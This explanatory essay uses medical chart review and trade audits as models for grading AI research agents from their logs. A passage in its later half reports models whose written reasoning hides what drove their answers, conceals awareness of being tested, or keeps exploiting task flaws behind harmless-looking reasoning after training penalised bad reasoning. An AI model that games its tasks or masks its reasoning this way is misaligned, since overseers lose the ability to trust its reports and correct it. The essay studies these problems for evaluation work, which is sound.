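# Retrospective Decision Review in Medicine and Finance as a Model for Grading AI Research Agents

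## Judging a decision by its record rather than its result

Decision review means using records to judge, after the fact, how good a decision was given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Hospitals have done this for about a century by reading patients' charts and discussing deaths and complications in meetings. Financial firms review their trades in a similar way. AI research agents now need the same kind of review. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop, planning experiments, running code and reading the results, often for days. The agent log is the stored record of the run, including messages, written reasoning, tool calls, code, outputs and files. A grader is a person or another AI model that rates decisions from that log.

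In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a run that would be hard to grade. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for computing. Its research question was about the "personas" of language models, meaning the characters a model can take on, and how far people can control them. The agent planned to make a positive main claim, that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviors outside the training. It dropped the claim after an early test found no effect, then used its computing time to show that the negative finding held for other models. Two researchers who had worked on the same question reviewed the resulting paper and rejected it, with a score of 2 out of 6.

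Kirgis and colleagues think the agents in their study gave up sensible hypotheses too quickly, after testing them on small datasets with methods too weak to find an effect. But the rejection of the paper doesn't establish this. To judge whether it was reasonable to drop the claim after that one test, a grader has to go back to the decision point, the place in the log where the agent chose among its options, and check what information the agent had at the time.

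### Why the result cannot settle it

Suppose the hypothesis had a 30% chance of being true before the test, and that a test of this kind reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the experiment was so small that it would detect a real effect only 40% of the time, a null result lowers the chance from 30% to about 21%. (This is Bayes' rule: 0.30 × 0.60, divided by the sum of 0.30 × 0.60 and 0.70 × 0.95.) If the experiment would detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance to about 4%. It is sensible to drop the idea at 4%, but hard to defend dropping it at 21% with most of the time and money left, because the small test provided little evidence against it and the agent could run a larger one.

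Now suppose that someone else runs the decisive experiment a year later.

| | The hypothesis turns out false | The hypothesis turns out true |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent dropped it after the large test** | Good decision, good result | Good decision, bad result |
| **Agent dropped it after the small test** | Bad decision, good result | Bad decision, bad result |

On these numbers, the hasty decision is still right 79% of the time, compared with 96% for the careful one. A grader who learned only that the hypothesis was false could hardly tell whether the decision was hasty or careful. Learning that the hypothesis was true would help more, since this happens about five times as often after the small test, but the agent might still have run the large test and been unlucky.

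Medicine has the same four cells. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, use the example of a heart operation that relieves pain and adds years of life but kills 8% of the patients who have it. The decision to operate on such patients is equally good or bad whether they live or die. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, give an example of a bad decision with a good outcome, in which heart-attack patients who were ideal candidates for clot-dissolving drugs never received them but lived anyway. Physicians do not regard that as good care. Baron and Hershey quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who treated every decision under uncertainty as a bet, so that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

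The case for ignoring results depends on how good the record is. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the judge has (typically the outcome), and information that both share. If the judge cannot find out what the decision-maker knew, or the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge, the outcome is a legitimate clue to what the decision-maker knew. A space-shuttle accident, for example, is some reason to suspect that somebody decided badly. In the example above, a grader learns something about the decision from the later experiment only if the log does not show how large a test the agent ran.

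### Three practices that face the same problem

In a chart review, which British hospitals call a case note review, a clinician reads the record of a patient's care after it has ended and rates that care. The reviewers are mostly physicians judging other physicians, sometimes in their own hospital. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes using these reviews to distinguish deaths that nobody could have prevented from those that better care might have averted. Insurers and governments have wanted the same information on a larger scale. *Guidelines for Structured Implicit Review of the Quality of Hospital Care* (Rubin, Kahn and colleagues, 1990), which provides a review form and guidelines, grew out of work on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Reviews are usually meant to measure care,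 though a low rating can turn into an accusation.

A morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference is a hospital meeting that discusses complications and deaths to learn from them. Its origins had more to do with blame. In the early 20th century Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, introduced cards that publicly documented each surgeon's results. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* recounts that his colleagues fiercely opposed this. Today a department reviews its own cases. Typically a resident (a doctor in specialty training) presents and a senior physician moderates, according to Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*. The stated aims are teaching and better care, and de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, advise departments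 to say at the start that the meeting's purpose is not to blame anyone. Cases usually reach the meeting because something went wrong, which fits poorly with judging decisions on their merits, since a bad decision that ended well will seldom come up.

In finance, reviewers often examine an order. A portfolio manager decides to buy a stock, and a trader or an algorithm carries out the purchase. Afterwards an analyst, a compliance officer or the client's consultant compares the price paid with a benchmark, such as the market price when the order reached the trading desk. If the stock was at $50.00 when the order arrived and the average purchase price was $50.10, the execution cost ten cents a share, regardless of whether the stock stood at $45 or $60 a month later. The benchmark is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under another choice, in this case an immediate purchase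 at the going price. Firms run these audits mainly to measure costs and to show clients and regulators that they sought good terms, although a large enough loss will also lead them to look for someone to hold responsible. The comparison doesn't show whether buying the stock was wise, which is a harder question.

### Structure, process and outcome

The standard terms for what a reviewer can assess come from *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966), which distinguishes structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, and staff qualifications and organization. Process is the care itself, including the information the physician gathered, the reasons for the diagnosis, and the choice and execution of treatment. Outcome is the patient's recovery, function and survival. For an AI research agent, structure would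 cover the model, tools, instructions and budget. Process would be the choices in the log, and outcome would be whether the findings held up or the paper was any good.

Decision review assesses process, and Donabedian gave several reasons for doing so. Outcomes reflect both how much medicine can do for a condition and whether the physician did it, and a reviewer may need to separate the two. Many factors besides care affect outcomes, and some outcomes take decades to appear. A bad outcome also does not show where in the chain of care the fault lay. Brook and colleagues add that process data are usually the more sensitive measure of quality, because errors in care do not always lead to poor outcomes.

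Process assessment can find a decision sound even when the decision-maker worked from false information. Donabedian observed that if a laboratory sends a physician a wrong report, a reviewer interested in the physician's reasoning may still judge it sound. The same applies to an agent that reasons well from a corrupted dataset, at least if it had no easy way to notice the corruption.

This approach requires someone to define good process. Donabedian considered ratings of process less stable and less final than measured outcomes, and he kept outcomes as the ultimate test of whether care works. Brook and colleagues hold that a process measure is credible only if differences in process have been shown to lead to differences in outcome. Results over many cases therefore have to justify the reviewer's standard, even though the result of a single decision doesn't count toward its grade. Medicine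 can often draw on clinical trials for this justification, but a grader of research agents would mostly be relying on statistical theory and the habits of good researchers to support a rule such as "don't abandon a hypothesis after one small test".

### Implicit, explicit and structured implicit review

In an implicit review, an expert judges quality by their own standards, without a checklist. Donabedian quotes one set of instructions for physicians to consider "whether you would have treated this particular patient in this particular fashion." An explicit review uses criteria set in advance. For a patient with diabetes, Brook and colleagues suggest asking whether an ophthalmologist examined the eyes that year and whether a professional examined the feet. A trained nurse or records technician can check these items, and the score is the proportion of criteria met.

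The dispute between explicit and implicit review is old. Paul Lembcke, an early advocate of explicit audits, argued that they freed hospitals from depending on expert judges, since "with a cookbook, anyone who can read can cook." Mildred Morehead and colleagues, who ran implicit reviews, replied that fixed criteria treat different patients as if they were alike, and that a reviewer needs the same flexibility as a competent physician. Donabedian, who reports both positions, saw the question as whether detailed criteria increase agreement among reviewers but reduce validity. Both positions were reasonable. Explicit criteria work well where the right action is known beforehand, but in much of medicine and nearly all of research it isn't.

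Structured implicit review is a compromise between explicit and implicit review: reviewers use their own judgment, but on a standard form that fixes which aspects to rate, in what order and on what scale. Broder, Oken and colleagues (2002), in *Outpatient Care*, describe it as specifying the key aspects of care and the sources of data while leaving judgments of quality to the individual reviewer. For the dropped hypothesis, an explicit criterion might be "the agent estimated how large an effect its test could detect before acting on the null result." An implicit reviewer would say whether they would have dropped it. On a structured form, the reviewer would separately rate the strength of the evidence, the alternatives the agent considered and its use of the remaining budget, then give an overall grade.

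### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers may differ wherever grading requires judgment. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent reviewers of the same cases agree beyond what chance would produce. If it is low, a grade depends heavily on who gave it.

The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree is the obvious measure, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 decisions and flag the ones they consider unreasonable.

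| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A does not flag** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 decisions, or 88%, which looks respectable. But each reviewer flags 10% of the decisions, and two people who flagged 10% at random would agree quite often too. Both would flag a given decision with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement the reviewers achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

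κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The low kappa reflects the disagreement in the table, where reviewer B flagged only four of the ten decisions that reviewer A flagged. The figures collected in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* suggest that a kappa of this size is not unusual in medical peer review.

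Kappa tends to fall when the thing the reviewers are looking for is rare, as serious errors usually are. If each reviewer had flagged half the decisions and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes the version used above, in which each reviewer flags at their own usual rate, and another in which both toss a fair coin. The fair-coin version also gives 0.76 for the original table. Statisticians have proposed alternatives to kappa for such reasons, and it is safest to publish the whole table along with the coefficient.

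Kappa in this form suits categories. For scores on a scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from raters or error. Suppose one reviewer scores four decisions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another scores the same four 2, 1, 6 and 5. They differ by a point every time, but they agree on which two decisions are poor and which two are good, and the ICC is about 0.91. If the scores are instead 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 4, 3, the reviewers still differ by a point every time, but every decision averages 3.5, so the ratings don't distinguish one decision from another and have no reliability. An ICC can therefore be high because the cases varied a lot, which is how *Profiling Quality of Care* explains the higher reliability of reviews for diabetes and hypertension.

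### Two ways the result gets into the grade

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If both know how the case ended, they may agree because knowing the outcome biased them in the same way.

Outcome bias is rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. Hindsight bias is overestimating, once the outcome is known, how foreseeable it was. As Baron and Hershey distinguish them, hindsight bias changes the judge's estimate of the odds, which may then change the grade. Outcome bias can change the grade directly, even when the judge knows the correct odds.

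The agent described earlier dropped its hypothesis after the large test, when the chance that it was true had fallen to 4%. If the hypothesis later proved true, a grader with hindsight bias would insist that the signs were there all along and that the agent should have put the chance much higher. A grader with outcome bias could accept the 4% and still mark the agent down. Recording the odds at the decision point guards against hindsight bias but does little about outcome bias. Outcome-blind review, in which the rater sees only what was available up to the decision point, is meant to prevent both. The experiments on outcome knowledge suggest that telling people to disregard the result is a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues did not review their agents' logs blind, since they were looking for the causes of failures they already knew about. They acknowledge that they may have spotted the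 failures they expected more readily than others.

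## What charts, trading records and agent logs leave out

An outcome-blind review needs a reliable account of what the decision-maker had available when deciding, but the reviewer takes that account from a record made for another purpose. Clinicians write charts to inform colleagues, satisfy payers and provide evidence in court. Trading systems log orders so that trades settle and regulators can trace them. The software that runs an AI agent stores its messages so that the run can continue and developers can find bugs. Each record has gaps that make sense for its original use but can mislead someone grading a decision.

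### Medical charts

The clinician under review or a junior colleague usually writes the chart, often after the event. To find out how far the chart departs from the care given, researchers need an independent witness, such as a standardized patient (an actor who presents a set case and then fills in a checklist of what the physician did). Luck, Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, sent actors to 20 randomly chosen physicians at two US Veterans Affairs medical centers. The actors portrayed patients with diabetes, lung disease, heart disease or low back pain, and the physicians did not know which patients were actors. For all 160 visits, the researchers scored the chart against the same explicit criteria the actors used.

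Physicians met 68% of the criteria on average according to the actors' reports, but 54% according to the charts. The charts contained 70% of the necessary care that the actors reported (sensitivity) and correctly had no entry for 81% of the care that the actors did not report (specificity). For every 100 necessary actions, these rates give roughly the following counts.

| | In the chart | Not in the chart | Total |
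|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor reported it** | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| **Actor did not report it** | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

A chart entry was decent evidence that the physician had done what it recorded, since the actor confirmed 48 of 54 entries (89%). A missing entry was much weaker evidence that the physician had not done something. A reviewer who read "not recorded" as "not done" would have been wrong in 20 of 46 cases (43%).

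The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gives a specificity of 64% for necessary care in what appears to be the same study. That would put the average chart score at about 59%, so the 81% fits the reported scores better.

*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) has the same design and probably covers the same visits. Its scores are higher, 76.2% by the actors' reports and 65.6% by the charts, but the gap is again more than ten points. The physicians also answered written versions of the cases and scored 71.0%. So asking physicians how they would treat such a patient gave a better estimate of their usual care than reading their notes on a patient they had treated. Written cases are useful for comparing groups of physicians, but they can't show what happened in a particular visit.

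The actors also make mistakes in their reports. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* checked actors' reports against audio recordings and found 91% agreement, 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If those rates held for the visits above, the actors' mistakes could explain up to about five of the 20 omissions and three of the six unsupported entries.

Medical records omit some kinds of care far more often than others. In one comparison with audio recordings from the systematic review, records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of advice on quitting smoking and 29% of alcohol counselling. A blood pressure reading is a number that somebody will look up later, whereas notes on a conversation take effort to write and may never be needed.

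The opposite error, recording care that did not happen, seems to become more common when payment depends on the note. US rules have tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995, and electronic records can fill in standard text automatically. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers shadow nine emergency physicians in training through 180 visits and record the audio. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. Their notes listed symptom questions for a median of 14 body systems, but the recordings supported a median of five. Observation confirmed 38.5% of the documented symptom reviews and 53.2% of the documented physical examinations that observers could check.

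The false entries were concentrated in examinations that mattered less to the patient's complaint. When patients came with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, while 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations of the same patients lacked it. The physicians mostly did the examinations that mattered to the complaint, so a note padded with routine findings may still be fairly reliable about the main problem.

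Neither set of studies examined whether the notes contained the physician's reasons. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, came closer by filming 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and comparing the talk at the bedside with the notes. A senior surgeon typically leads the round while an intern writes. Of 1,230 points that would seriously affect care if lost, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. In one case the surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed because of the infection risk, but the intern wrote that it should stay in. The interns' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, so what a reviewer learns about the surgeon depends heavily on which intern wrote the notes.

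Treloar and colleagues classed discussion of how the team reached a decision, but not the decision itself, as "minor", because leaving it out would do the patient little harm. The notes recorded 55% of minor points correctly and omitted about 41%. This classification is sensible for patient care, but that discussion is what reviewers of a decision most need.

Other audits show the same preference for conclusions. In a Pakistani lung department, *From History to Plan* found a management plan in 75% of admission notes but an initial impression or list of possible diagnoses in only 11%. In a British hospital, *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* found that about half of working diagnoses named a single condition, and nearly three quarters of those showed no sign of uncertainty. Some of these cases were presumably straightforward. In the others, the note would look the same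 whether the physician had weighed two diagnoses and recorded the one they chose or had never thought of a second.

### Trading records and decision journals

A trading order record typically gives the security, the quantity, any price limit, the time the order went out, and the price and time of each partial purchase. Computers record most of this as it happens, and the broker and the exchange keep their own copies, so a trader can't easily leave out or alter an entry.

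Trading records contain little about why anyone placed an order and nothing about decisions that produced no order. A portfolio manager may spend a week considering whether to sell a falling stock and then keep it. That may be the manager's most consequential choice of the year, but someone reading the records would not know it had been made.

A pre-trade rationale is a short statement of the manager's reasons, filed before the order. A decision journal is a running collection of these statements, and it can include decisions to do nothing. For the stock in the earlier example, bought at about $50, a useful entry might give a 60% chance that a new factory opens by June, compared with the roughly 30% that the manager thinks the price implies. It would add that the manager considered waiting for the March results, and would sell if the company failed to get its permit. Whatever the stock's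 later price, a reviewer can then ask whether 60% was defensible on the information available that day, whether waiting was the better option, and, if the company didn't get the permit, whether the manager sold.

If a journal records probabilities, reviewers can also check a manager's forecasts over many decisions. If a manager makes 50 independent forecasts at 60%, about 30 should come true, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.5. If only 20 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the manager is probably overconfident. This check assesses the manager's forecasts as a whole but doesn't grade any one trade.

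There is little direct evidence that journals improve investment decisions or the reviews of those decisions. The argument for keeping journals is mostly an inference from hindsight bias, since an entry with a reliable timestamp keeps that bias out of the manager's account of a trade.

The emergency-room notes suggest that if a firm makes the rationale compulsory and nobody reads it, managers will probably fill the box with stock phrases about attractive valuations. Even a careful entry might not give the real reason. A manager who bought because rivals were buying could write a plausible paragraph about cash flow. The journal records the reasons the manager was willing to state before the result came in. A reviewer has no good way to test whether those reasons led to the purchase, though researchers can run that test on AI agents.

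### What an agent log captures

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, analyzes 6,390 agent logs, which it calls transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. The agents were built on nine models and attempted 71 hacking exercises. The logs contained information that a pass rate would not show. For instance, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which is a different kind of failure from being unable to do it.

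An agent's log records actions better than any medical chart does. The software running the agent records each tool call (such as a request to run a program or search the web) and its output at the time, so a failed experiment stays in the log even if the agent never mentions it again. The log still has gaps. For example, a script may run for hours and save its results to a file whose contents never appear in the log, which is one reason to give a grader the code and files as well.

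Many logs also include pages of reasoning that the agent wrote just before an action, often called the chain of thought. This reasoning can include options the agent considered and rejected, which charts and order records rarely do. A grader can rely on it only to the extent that it matches what determined the action.

### Whether the written reasoning drove the action

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

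Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, which Young took as a baseline, had found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was only 35.5% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before. This influence seems relevant to a research agent, which works for days on top of its own earlier conclusions.

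Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the answer. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. A grader who reads only the agent's final report would therefore miss a good deal of what is in the full log.

These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed with a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports an even larger effect with agents in a social simulation. The measured gap between what the agents had decided and what they did varied tenfold, depending on whether the researchers inferred the decision from free text or had the agent mark it with an explicit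 tag. An explicit tag at each decision point would be easy to add to a research agent's log.

Planted hints are also rather artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Most of these experiments used models with their reasoning switched off. In reasoning models, the researchers still found many behaviors whose cause a reader could not easily predict from the written reasoning, including some in which the reasoning was unfaithful.

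They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI model predict the effect of an edit. None did better than the transcript alone. So for now, a grader who distrusts the written reasoning can't simply examine the model's internal activity instead. Rerunning edited prompts works better, and an investigation costs about $1 to $2, at least for short conversations.

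An agent's written reasoning is still worth reviewing, because in at least one task it helped produce the agent's action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move a file that was either locked or unlocked. With its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for the unlocked version and left the rest of the history unchanged. The agent now moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with one small Qwen model and 41 of 104 with another, about as often as it moved files that really were unlocked.

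Agents in the social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions often did not follow from the reasoning that preceded them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) similarly found that models solving school mathematics often reached the right answer through invalid steps, especially on harder problems. An agent's statement that it will drop a hypothesis is therefore a reasonable guide to what it does next, but the grader has to work out independently whether the agent's evidence supports dropping it.

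Most of the evidence on the newest commercial models comes from their developers. Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Kirgis and colleagues' study, was a good reflection of what the model went on to do. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, does not always put into words its awareness of being tested or graded, and that its reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The later reports are less reassuring, but the tests differed, so they don't establish a trend across the industry.

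Grading could make agents' logs less reliable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites experiments in which developers penalized bad reasoning during training, and the models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks while giving reasoning that looked harmless. Training agents on grades for how sensible their reasoning sounds may have the same result.

A grader can treat this text somewhat like a chart. If the agent wrote that its test was too small and then ran a larger one, the text and the action support each other. If the text doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that it was absent.

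### Reasoning that never reaches the log

Most of the hint experiments used models whose full reasoning researchers can read, but graders of commercial agents often see less. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, customers never receive the raw reasoning of the company's current models, but they can get a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, even the summary is off unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of withholding raw reasoning and providing summaries only on request.

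So whoever sets up the run decides, perhaps without thinking about it, whether a later grader will see any of this reasoning. If they do request the summaries, the grader is like someone reading an intern's notes of a surgeon's remarks. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may well be true, but a passing doubt about sample size might not count as a key idea, even though a grader would badly want to see it. Graders inside the laboratories can have a fuller record, since OpenAI monitors the complete reasoning of its internal agents.

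Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states, so there is no text to withhold. Another component can translate these states into words, but *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that monitors reading the translations did not always match monitors reading ordinary written reasoning.

### What the agent no longer had

A long log can also mislead a grader by containing more than the agent could still see. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run outgrows the window, the agent replaces the earlier material with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the full history may remain in storage, but the agent stops acting on it. The model no longer receives anything the summary left out, even though a grader can still read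 it in the log.

Compacting an agent's context can lose much of the information in it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs into Claude's context, compressed them about 37-fold and then asked about 20 of them. The model answered 40% correctly and reported the other 60% as lost, though many runs would need less compression than this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested agents on longer tasks and found that, of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agent can't easily notice the problem, because errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026).

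Suppose the agent in the earlier example calculated on the first day that its small test would detect a real effect only 40% of the time. After two compactions, that figure is no longer in the agent's context. The test finds no effect, and the agent drops the hypothesis. This looks reckless to a grader with the whole log, since the agent had worked out how weak the test was, but it might look reasonable to a grader who saw only the text the agent still had.

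An agent working from a faulty summary is in a similar position to Donabedian's physician with the false laboratory report, except that the agent usually wrote the summary itself and could also have repeated the calculation. It seems fair to grade the decision on what was in the context at the time, and to count the bad summary as a separate failure of the system. This requires a log that keeps each summary and marks where it took effect. A grader with only the full history would blame the agent for ignoring information it no longer had.

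### The three records compared

Another advantage of agent logs is that developers can restart a run from the decision point if they saved the files and context and the model is still available. *Project Ariadne* (2026), for example, changes a single reasoning step and reruns the agent from there. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment, and an analyst who replays a trade against past prices has to guess how the market would have reacted to a different order.

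| | Medical chart | Trading record | Agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Omits much of the care given and includes some that was not; rejected options are rare | Orders, prices and times are nearly complete; decisions not to trade are missing | Tool calls and their outputs are nearly complete; some results sit in separate files, and the log may show material the agent had lost |
| **Authorship** | The clinician under review or a junior colleague, often afterwards | Trading systems, at the time; the manager writes any rationale | Software records the actions, at the time; the model under review writes the reasoning, which another model may summarize |
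| **Stated reasons** | Plans are common, reasons sparse | Usually absent without a journal | Often long, but may omit what drove the choice; some developers withhold the full text |
| **Can the decision be replayed?** | No | In part, with assumptions about how the market would react | Yes, if the saved state and the model are available, though results vary between runs |

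## How a structured chart review form works

A chart with many gaps leaves the reviewer a lot of room for interpretation, and a structured form reduces it. One example is the Structured Judgement Review (SJR) of the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in Britain. The College wanted a standard national method to replace varying local ones (Royal College of Physicians, *RCP's National Mortality Case Record Review programme leaves a lasting legacy*, 2019). The SJR grew out of work by Hutchinson and colleagues, and one of their published cases shows what a reviewer does.

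### One review from start to finish

A review starts with choosing the cases. Hutchinson and colleagues had 40 physicians each review 30 to 40 consecutive patients with heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), for a total of 1,566 patients, of whom 119 died. Hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) mainly use the SJR for deaths, and they choose which deaths to review. Since September 2024, a medical examiner, who is a senior doctor, has had to scrutinize every death in England and Wales by reading the relevant records, talking to the certifying doctor and hearing any concerns from the family. *Mortality Management Policy (Learning from Deaths)* (Marshall and Tansley, 2026) sets out how one English hospital trust then refers a small number of cases for further review.

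Hospitals vary widely in the share of deaths they select for a structured judgement review (SJR). Oxford University Hospitals' *Learning From Deaths Report* (2026) lists 13 completed SJRs in a quarter with 717 deaths, though every death got some form of mortality review. The reasons for an SJR included a patient's learning disability, concerns from staff or families, and a coroner's inquest. In one division covered by Dorset County Hospital's *Learning from Deaths Report Q4 2024 25* (2025), 50 of 59 deaths required an SJR, and 21 SJRs had been outstanding for over two months. *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports*, which covers the first year of national reporting, found that trusts reviewed or investigated between 0.2% and 100% of their deaths. Counts of poor care are not comparable between hospitals that select deaths so differently.

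A reviewer who receives a case because of a complaint also knows that somebody was worried about it. The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) suggests that the College's outside reviews of hospital services include about ten randomly selected cases alongside five that raised concerns. The random cases provide a baseline. If a lapse is as common in them as in the other five, it is probably the service's normal practice and doesn't explain what was different about those five.

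The next step is to prepare the record. Hutchinson and colleagues' reviewers read ordinary notes from their own hospitals, so they could see who had died. In *Implicit Review Instrument to Evaluate Quality of Care Delivered by Physicians* (Marcin, Romano and colleagues, 2018), a study of children's emergency care, coordinators removed everything that identified the patient, physician or hospital. They gave reviewers only the records and test results that the physician could have seen during the visit, which is close to a full outcome-blind review. The outcome is harder to hide in an SJR of a death, but a coordinator could hold back the later pages until the reviewer had scored the earlier ones.

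The reviewers in Hutchinson and colleagues' study were specialists in the senior years of their training. They trained for a full day, working through notes in pairs with tutors, then all judging the same case and comparing their findings. The reviewer's profession also affects what a review contains. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, had doctors, nurses and non-clinical audit staff review the same notes. The audit staff mostly reported facts, the nurses described the process of care and implied some judgments, and the doctors more often said outright whether the treatment was right.

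The reviewer then rates each phase of care. For example, one patient came to the hospital with worsening COPD and died there. The reviewer's scores, from 1 (worst) to 6, and comments were roughly as follows.

| Phase | Score | Reviewer's comments |
|---|---|---|
| **Admission** | 4 | Took a good history, but did not rule out a blood clot in the lung or heart failure, although the patient had risk factors for both |
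| **Initial management** | 4 | Gave the right drugs, but nobody recorded the chest X-ray result |
| **Later management** | 2 | Considered early discharge although blood tests showed no improvement; blamed breathlessness on anxiety; changed to inhalers too soon; nurses wrongly withheld tablets |
| **Overall** | 3 | Treated him properly at first, but did not step up treatment until his breathing was failing badly; never considered intensive care |

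Each of these phases can contain many decisions. The score of 2 for later management covers the change to inhalers, the withheld tablets and the delay in stepping up treatment, which were separate decisions by different people. Only the reviewer's comments distinguish them.

Hutchinson and colleagues defined every point on the scale. A 6 is excellent care that met current best practice, while 5 and 4 allow for minor lapses. A 3 means one significant lapse and a 2 more than one, in both cases without the potential to harm the patient. A 1 means at least one significant lapse that harmed the patient or could have. By these definitions the overall 3 is hard to defend, though nobody could have noticed this from the number alone. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that the reviewer could have given a 2. Read literally, the definitions point to a 1, because the reviewer also wrote that earlier referral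 to intensive care might have changed the outcome.

Reviewers using today's SJR score phases of care from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and skip any phase that does not apply. The phases include care during a procedure, care around an operation and end-of-life care. Of the 57 reviews the Dorset County Hospital division completed that quarter, 44 have no score for care around an operation.

Comments are as much a part of the SJR as scores. In Hutchinson and colleagues' study the two mostly matched. Reviewers wrote 48 negative and 13 positive comments about the deaths they scored 1, and 6 negative and 127 positive comments about those they scored 6. About 83% of all comments stated a judgment outright, such as a complaint about a "pitiful dose" of a drug, instead of just noting that a test was missing. But 6 of the 21 low-scoring cases had no explicit clinical judgment to justify the score,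 and Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that some reviewers were uncomfortable criticizing very poor care directly. In 12 low-scoring cases the reviewer's concern was poor management, and in 11 of these the problem was several smaller errors that added up rather than a single main one.

The reviewer judges the overall score separately, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn against comparing it with an average of the phase scores. One of their patients had excellent care until moments before death, and an average would have hidden the lapse. The College also uses a scale from NCEPOD, a British inquiry into deaths and other patient outcomes, for its outside reviews. The top grade means that care met a standard "you would accept from yourself, your trainees and your institution." For lower grades, the reviewer says whether clinical care, organizational care or both could have been better.

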